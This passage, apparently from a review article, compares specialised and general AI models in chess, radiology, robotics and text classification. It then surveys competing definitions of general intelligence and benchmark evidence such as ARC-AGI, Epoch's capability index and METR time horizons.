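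On small tables, a general model has displaced many models that were each trained for a single table. However, it works only on tables and cannot hold a conversation.

### Chess

Specialised chess engines were still far stronger than language models in 2025. Stockfish, the engine that lost to AlphaZero in 2017, has since added a small neural network to its search and is rated above 3,600 on engine rating lists. In August 2025, eight general models played a knockout tournament organised by Kaggle, a Google company. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Kimi K2 lost its match because it repeatedly failed to find legal moves.

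The rating formula turns a difference into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 2,400 points below the opponent should score about one point in a million games. Engine ratings and Carlsen's guess are on different scales, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a rough guide is enough here. General models have improved since Carlsen's guess, but they would have to improve hugely to compete with chess engines.

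Specialised chess models owe their advantage over chatbots to training and, at the very top, to search, rather than to a different design. In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on positions evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish, taken from 10 million games. With 270 million weights and no search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, about as high as a strong grandmaster's. It learned from about 15 billion evaluations of moves, whereas a chatbot learns chess mostly from game records and books.

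### Medical images

Radiologists also remained well ahead of general models in 2025, though the models were catching up fast. Radiology's Last Exam, a test by researchers in India, consists of 50 difficult cases to diagnose from X-rays and other scans. Experienced radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best general model in the original comparison, 30%. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro passed the trainees with 51%. Each case is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The models of 2026 may have closed more of the gap.

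The test included no dedicated imaging networks, and most couldn't have completed it because it covered many diseases and several kinds of scan. A network built to detect bleeding in the brain, for example, does only that. A hospital choosing between such a network and a general model needs to compare how well each detects bleeds on the hospital's own scans, because a general model's score on rare, difficult cases doesn't show how many bleeds it would miss in a week of ordinary ones.

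Part of the general models' difficulty may arise after the network has taken in the picture. Rezaee describes an experiment in which a model's vision component retained much more information than its written answers conveyed. In another experiment, shuffling the patches of a picture changed the answers relatively little, even though their arrangement often matters. These experiments didn't use medical scans, but a radiologist's diagnosis often depends on exactly where something is.

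### Robots

For robots, the choice is often between one control network (a "policy") for many tasks and a separate one for each. In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute compared the two, using policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data from many tasks. It ran 1,800 real-world trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Pretrained policies fine-tuned for a task generally beat policies trained only on that task. They also coped better with changed conditions and needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, the multitask policies had no consistent advantage over single-task ones.

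*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, seems at first to favour specialisation. The study tested robots on 100 simulated household tasks, with ten trials of each. One policy shared across all the tasks completed 27.2% of trials, while a collection of policies trained on subsets of the tasks completed 40.6%.

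Specialisation is only one possible reason for the difference. For each task, the researchers used earlier evaluations to pick a policy and its execution settings, while the shared policy was a single saved version of one network. For the first 50 tasks, the collection contained 25 saved versions. Even versions of equal average quality will have different strengths, so picking the best one for each task helps. A fairer test would also pick from 25 saved versions of the shared policy and the same range of settings for each task. The researchers say that the gain comes from both specialisation and these choices. The published figures come from records that they selected from their evaluation batches.

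The same study has clearer evidence for broad training. On a subset of 12 tasks, a policy that started from a general vision-language model completed 13.3% of trials, while one that started from a policy pretrained on all 100 tasks completed 39.7%. This agrees with Toyota's finding that specialisation works best after broad training.

General models are also beginning to control robots directly. The study cites an evaluation on 42 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, ranked above 40 publicly available robot policies without training for those tasks. It still had trouble with precise and fast movements.

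### The cost of ten million labels

A specialised model can also be worth keeping because it is cheap to run. Suppose a company wants to sort 10 million documents of 500 tokens each into a few categories, and a fine-tuned model with 0.1 billion weights does this well enough. At one operation per weight and token, the job takes

10⁷ × 500 × 10⁸ = 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

A rented graphics processor that sustains 2 × 10¹³ of these operations a second, well below the peak of a data-centre chip, finishes in about seven hours, which costs $14 at $2 an hour.

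In October 2025, Anthropic set the list price of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. This estimate uses that price for the general model and assumes that each request adds 100 tokens of instructions and each answer takes five tokens.

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 billion | $5,000 |
| Instructions | 1 billion | $1,000 |
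| Answers | 50 million | $250 |
| Total | 6.05 billion | $6,250 |

The general model costs about 450 times as much to run. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the bill rises by $15,000.

But building the small model costs $4,000 if people label 5,000 documents at 50 cents each and an engineer's time costs $1,500. The small model therefore becomes cheaper only after about 6.4 million documents. It saves roughly $2,200 on this job, but it would be the more expensive choice if the general model's provider charged half price for work that can wait overnight, as several do. If the same number of documents arrives every month, the small model is much cheaper. If the categories change every month, the company has to pay for new labels each time, while the general model only needs a new instruction.

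Correcting errors can cost more than either bill. In this example, each percentage point of accuracy lost means errors in another 100,000 documents, which would cost $5,000 to correct at five cents each.

The company can also combine the two. The general model could label the 5,000 training documents for about $3, and the small model could learn from them and process the rest. The small model would then copy some of the general model's mistakes, so people should still check a sample.

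### General models that direct specialised ones

A general model can also choose, build or supervise the specialised models that do the work. Rezaee considers this the strongest recent evidence that language models have practical value for structured data. One of the review's examples, MLE-STAR, finds existing machine-learning models, tests which parts matter and improves them. It earned medals in 64% of the data-science contests it was evaluated on. In an industrial example, a group of language-model agents cut the time needed to prepare input variables for predictive models from three weeks to one day.

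It is unclear how much the language model contributes to these results. A simpler program that tries many variations and keeps the best might achieve part of the same gain. Researchers settled this question for forecasters by removing the language model and measuring the change in performance, but they have rarely run that experiment on systems like these.

In the household-robot study's complete system, a general model with 27 billion weights, Qwen3.8-27B, monitors the specialised policies. When something goes wrong, it uses other programs to locate the objects and writes an instruction, such as to lift a coffee filter, realign it and lower it again. A small added network, the adapter, converts this instruction and the other evidence into changes inside the policy. The complete system finished 45.4% of trials, compared with 40.6% for the policies alone.

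On 12 tasks, the researchers kept the policies fixed and varied only the correction. The success rate rose from 41.7% without the adapter to 52.5% with it, but fell to 43.3% when they withheld both the written instructions and the object locations. Most of the benefit therefore depended on this guidance, though the test did not separate the effects of the language and the spatial information.

The quality of the supervisor matters too. For the contest's hidden test, memory limits forced the team to use a general model with only 2 billion weights as the supervisor. The system completed 32.1% of trials, barely more than the 31.0% completed by the team's entry without a supervisor. In the team's own tests, the smaller model was less accurate at detecting when to intervene and sometimes interrupted a robot that was doing fine.

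## Definitions of general intelligence and how each is scored

A general model that supervises a robot may be closer to general intelligence than the policies it supervises, depending on the definition. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book. Later definitions measure different things, so an improvement may count as progress under one but not another.

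### Reward in every computable environment

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, such as a game of chess or a bet on two coins that may be biased. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn from what happens. Its score is

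Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

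Suppose the shortest program for chess is 500 bits, and the shortest for a game that rewards alternating between two buttons is 20 bits (both lengths are invented). Playing chess perfectly then adds at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, to an agent's score. Collecting half the reward in the button game adds about 5 × 10⁻⁷. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore has very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation and usually picks the best one.

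This scale gives little weight to tasks that take very long programs to describe. A stronger chess engine therefore scores barely higher, while a learner that picks up simple patterns in many settings scores much higher. But medicine and company management also take very long programs to describe, so getting better at them would barely change the score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the differences to be small, but even a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the sum can also be taken over a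 more restricted set of environments, which makes testing more practical but again requires choosing which environments to include.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He objects to measuring skill itself because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or more training data. For a game-playing network, he treats the program that builds and trains the network as the intelligent system, and the trained network as only a "skill program". By this definition, any intelligence in AlphaZero belongs to DeepMind's training method, and the finished chess network has only skill.

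His measure, slightly simplified, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p_C · GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value people place on doing so. The sum covers the possible courses of training C that get the learner to that level, each weighted by its probability p_C. The fraction at the end contains the main idea. Its three parts are shares of the shortest program that solves the task:

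- P, for priors, is the share that the learner already has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training. If the learner has to receive the same information again before absorbing it, that counts again.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that it can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest solution to the training examples.

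In this example, two learners take up a new card game whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both already know 100 relevant bits, the practice games contain another 300, and both end up playing equally well. The quick learner absorbs the 300 bits the first time, while the slow one has to see them three times. The third column below is for a program whose developer wrote most of the solution into it. All the figures are invented.

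| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Mostly built-in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | 100 bits | 100 bits | 900 bits |
| Received in training | 300 bits | 900 bits | 50 bits |
| Left to work out | 600 bits | 600 bits | 50 bits |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

A test of final skill would give all three the same score. Chollet's measure rates the quick learner far above the other two and gives the program with the built-in solution almost nothing.

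Preparing for new cases that differ from the old ones can take more information than fitting the old ones. In one of Chollet's examples, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The very short rule "true if the number is above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

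Progress in Chollet's sense means needing less prior knowledge or less practice to reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks. DQN's 924 hours of practice at Frostbite would count heavily against it, however high its final score. Language models are harder to score because the result depends on when the task is taken to begin. If it begins when a user types a prompt, everything relevant that the model learned in pretraining counts as prior knowledge. GPT-3 would get little credit for translating "milk" after two examples, because it had already learned French in pretraining.

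The formula also relies on shortest programs, so it can't be computed exactly. Chollet proposed approximating it with tests that assume only knowledge people are probably born with, such as object persistence, the goals of agents, and basic number and geometry. He said such tests should not be used on AI systems that have more prior knowledge than this. In his own test, ARC, the solver must infer a rule from a few small grids. Researchers now widely use ARC on language models despite this restriction.

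Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet rejects a universal scale. He thinks people can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on human-relevant tasks, and that generality is a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

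### Paid work and levels of performance

Other definitions measure performance. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, AI progresses as it takes on more paid work, by whatever method. The charter doesn't list the tasks or specify a test.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance separately from its generality. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaZero, for example, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris's team classed the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because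 they covered a wide range of tasks but performed worse than the median skilled adult on most of them.

Improving a chess engine raises its performance but not its generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarises the proposal by Morris's team as saying that Competent AGI is the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Morris's team did not supply a set of tests, so two people who choose different tasks can disagree about a system's level.

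### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gives a more detailed scoring method. Under its definition, an AGI has to be at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had disagreed about how to fix deep learning. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

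| Ability, each worth 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

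Each ability has parts that are scored separately. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for discovering rules and none for a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. Both models scored none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Graders can test this by asking, for example, what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, when he never fought there. Storage includes recalling the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend.

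The paper specifies tasks with examples, and people grade the systems by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train on the exact questions, but two careful graders may give different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is not an estimate for models from late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI gives no extra credit for a better chess engine or for a model that earns its owner more money. They cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered treating $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, and object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions. Their definition leaves out physical skills, and they warn that it doesn't directly predict how many jobs AI will automate.

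### How the choice of average changes the score

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference to the score. If sight, hearing and speed were excluded, GPT-5 would score 44 out of 70 points, or 63%.

The type of average makes a far bigger difference. Adding up the points lets a strength make up for a weakness. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, doesn't allow this when a score is zero. On a scale of 0 to 100 for each ability, GPT-5's geometric mean is

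(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-4's is also zero, so all the progress between the two models disappears.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a stricter average because mental abilities depend on one another, and a system can be limited by its weakest part. The measure uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

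When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average of the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and low scores pull it down even more when p is negative. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

Formulas with a zero in them break down when p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number. The size of that number affects the result. With GPT-5's published scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of about 15, while 0.000001% gives about 10. (Fourati reports 16, starting from a total of 58 instead of 57.)

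The measure is also extremely sensitive to the first point a model earns. If graders had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for storage, its total would have risen only from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 49, and Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to 48%. Two graders might easily disagree by one point. Fourati notes that 24% and 7% are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests, but two such matches are weak support when there are so many tests to choose from.

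Fourati is right that the total hides a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores, which avoids having to choose an average.

### Percentiles among adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another profile of ten abilities, but they compare systems with samples of people. Eight of the abilities are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

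Researchers would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private and having an independent party check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

A percentile has a clearer meaning than a grader's four points out of ten, and it makes progress easy to recognise. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger,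 but scoring above the median in all ten still requires a more even profile than most people have.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored any real system this way, so the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Legg, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 levels, has gone from measuring intelligence as a sum over all computable environments to measuring it by comparison with high-school graduates.

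Burnell's and Hendrycks's teams also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long prompts and web search as workarounds that hide a lack of memory. They suggest that real storage might be something like a LoRA module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Burnell and colleagues don't mind how a system gets its results, and would test it together with its harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and memory. A chatbot that looks up its own notes could therefore pass their memory test. They admit this causes problems, because searching the internet for a historical date doesn't test a system's memory. They say that people in the comparison should at least get the same tools.

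### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones examined how much the verdict on a system depends on the definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of human abilities or on learning efficiency. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so other raters might disagree on details, but different verdicts are to be expected from formulas that measure such different things.

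More evidence about the systems won't settle a disagreement over how to define general intelligence. Who picks the definition can also matter, because some contracts give companies rights that depend on whether AGI has been achieved.

### Fast adaptation as a goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal. They argue that people are specialists who evolved to be good at what survival required, and that people feel general only because they can't see their blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is excellent at chess compared with other people, but poor compared with a program that is easy to write today.

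One proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. It could still specialise, so an AI that predicts protein shapes would not also need to fold laundry. The measure is how fast a system acquires new skills.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

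An ordinary laptop also meets the objection's standard, since it can run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that. Still, the chess example shows only that people are worse than machines at one task, not that they are narrow. Carlsen also learned to speak, read and cook with the same brain, which Stockfish can't do. Hendrycks, Morris and Chollet all use "general intelligence" to mean this human breadth, and Chollet says it is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but renaming it wouldn't change any of the scores.

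The new goal is also hard to measure. Unlike Chollet's formula, speed alone doesn't control for what a system already knows, so a model pretrained on medical text will learn a medical task quickly even if it's generally a slow learner. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but checking that a system can adapt to any human task would require one too. They also leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful.

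### What the "no free lunch" theorem implies

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method does better on average than any other across all possible problems if every problem counts equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published it for search methods in 1997, a year after Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples.

A learner that sees two binary digits and has to predict a third faces eight possible sequences. If it repeats the second digit, it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. If it predicts the opposite, it is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets exactly four right, so no rule does better than random guessing when averaged over all eight sequences.

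This holds only if all eight sequences are equally common. If the digits record whether it rained on consecutive days, and each day has a 70% chance of matching the day before, repeating the last digit is right 70% of the time and predicting the opposite is right 30% of the time. Most problems people care about, including predicting the weather, have regularities that a learner can use.

The theorem also applies to specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a model of successful specialisation. AlphaFold would do no better than guessing if its performance were averaged over every conceivable relation between proteins and shapes. It works because real proteins follow physical and evolutionary patterns. The theorem shows, as Chollet also concludes, that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, but it doesn't show that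 those assumptions must suit only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. But that definition gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so a learner that looks for simple patterns can beat one that acts at random. No real machine could get the highest possible score, but a scale can rank systems even if none of them can reach the top.

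Their argument from limited resources is separate from the theorem and stronger. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. The argument assumes that effort spent on one task is useless for the others, but in the transfer experiments with photographs and robots, networks could use what they learned from one task on another. Tasks can also compete for a network's capacity, which may be why Gato did worse at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. How much a system gains from specialising therefore depends on the tasks, the data and the size of the model.

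Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to predict those structures less well than a specialist system, unless it develops specialised parts. They count many large language models as specialised in this way, because these models use only some of their parts to process each token. Because they allow this exception, a single model that beat every specialist would not prove them wrong.

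## What tests show about the distance to general intelligence

No definition of general intelligence has a test that covers all of it, so researchers test parts of it. They give models puzzles with unstated rules, compare scores across many exams, and ask people whether a model's work is good enough to sell. The 2026 results are hard to reconcile. In September, one model got almost every point on a set of unfamiliar games, yet in July the best system had produced acceptable work on only about a sixth of a set of freelance projects.

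### ARC-AGI, from coloured grids to games

Chollet's test ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the first grids show green lines on black, some of which form closed loops. In the second grids, the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow. Most people see the rule after an example or two. Memorising where the yellow cells were doesn't help, because the loops in the new grid have different shapes and positions.

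Language models did badly on these puzzles for five years, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% within the cost limit of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The o3 model that OpenAI released a few weeks later solved about 3% of them, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77.1%.

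Both versions show the solver everything at once, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as measures of "passive" intelligence. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess the goal and reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. About 500 members of the public played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system's score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs.

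The best of the leading models scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Six months later, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings, which control how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost in thousands of dollars, standard harness | Cost in thousands of dollars, provider's harness |
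|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

### Why the harness mattered so much

A language model retains nothing between requests, so in a game that lasts hundreds of turns, its only record of earlier moves is what the harness sends it again. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Astra's notes were compact, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier requests and compresses long conversations so that they still fit.

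Astra had the same weights with both harnesses, so it was able to work out the rules of nearly all the games. With the standard harness, it apparently failed to write down some of the information it needed, or lost track of it. The gap was widest at the low setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the provider's. On the games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's harness. ARC Prize can't read Astra's hidden reasoning, so it is unclear which missing information lowered the score.

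Both figures describe one model at one time, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% isn't an improvement over time. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' scores on the standard harness. ARC Prize uses it for that comparison and will list the two kinds of result separately from now on.

It is debatable which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. A person who has played for half an hour remembers the earlier levels without taking notes, which is a reason to think the provider's harness is fairer. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and Astra falls well short of that standard.

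With the provider's harness, Astra at its maximum setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. In terms of Chollet's formula, however, the number of actions measures only the experience a learner receives during the task, not what it knew beforehand, and Astra's training may have included many similar games.

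### Whether abilities rise together

Someone with a large vocabulary is usually better than average at arithmetic too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed such links between mental tests to a common factor, which he called general intelligence, or g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks.

The method is principal component analysis. It looks for the one weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If there are K tests and every pair of them has the same correlation r, this first component accounts for

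share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With four tests, a correlation of 0.9 gives a share of (1 + 2.7) / 4, or 92.5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would be 25%. Krakauer applied the method separately to four periods, using two mathematics tests, a programming test and a test of general knowledge.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
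| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that at first companies all built larger versions of the same design, so every ability improved at once. Later they began to specialise, for instance in long reasoning or code, and the common factor weakened.

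The drop to 64% is weak evidence for this. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component can arise by chance, and with seven models one shuffle in twenty gave 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce a component that large more often, and he accepts that no significance test is possible with so few. The tests had also become too easy. Once most models score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations between scores even if the underlying abilities are still correlated. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is less doubtful, but it is based on only 15 models.

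Across 19 models with complete results on five tests, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77%. That is still more than the 40 to 60% typical when people are tested, so a model that does unusually well for its date on one of these tests probably does well on the others.

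Krakauer also reports that, once the common factor is removed, progress in one ability comes at the expense of others. The arithmetic alone would produce most of this result. The common factor is almost exactly the average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, with high ones offset by low ones. With five equally variable tests, the remainders have an average correlation of −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science questions, and simple arithmetic with programming.

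### One number for all tests

The research organisation Epoch AI summarises many benchmarks in a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its model gives each AI system a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the published results. Two systems can then be compared even if nobody gave them the same tests. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

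Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a 14-point gain raises the expected score from 50% to 80%, and another 14 points raise it to 94%. This is why models so quickly approach the maximum score on benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reached 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost the same, so the order of the two is uncertain.

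Epoch's line is based on released models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also examined unreleased ones at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

A single score can't show whether different abilities rise together, because the formula assumes that one number per model is enough. If a company improved only its model's mathematics, the index would still go up. The scale also has no point that represents human ability, so the rise of 14 points a year shows how fast models are improving but not how far they are from human level.

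### How long a task models can finish

METR measures progress in human working time. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the models' results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would therefore fail at half of week-long tasks. With β = 1, it would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour ones.

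By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The newest values depend partly on METR's estimates of how long the added tasks would take people.

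The same multiple on this scale can be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the chart exaggerates their progress in those years. Outside that range, Fithian found that the relation between human time and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes.

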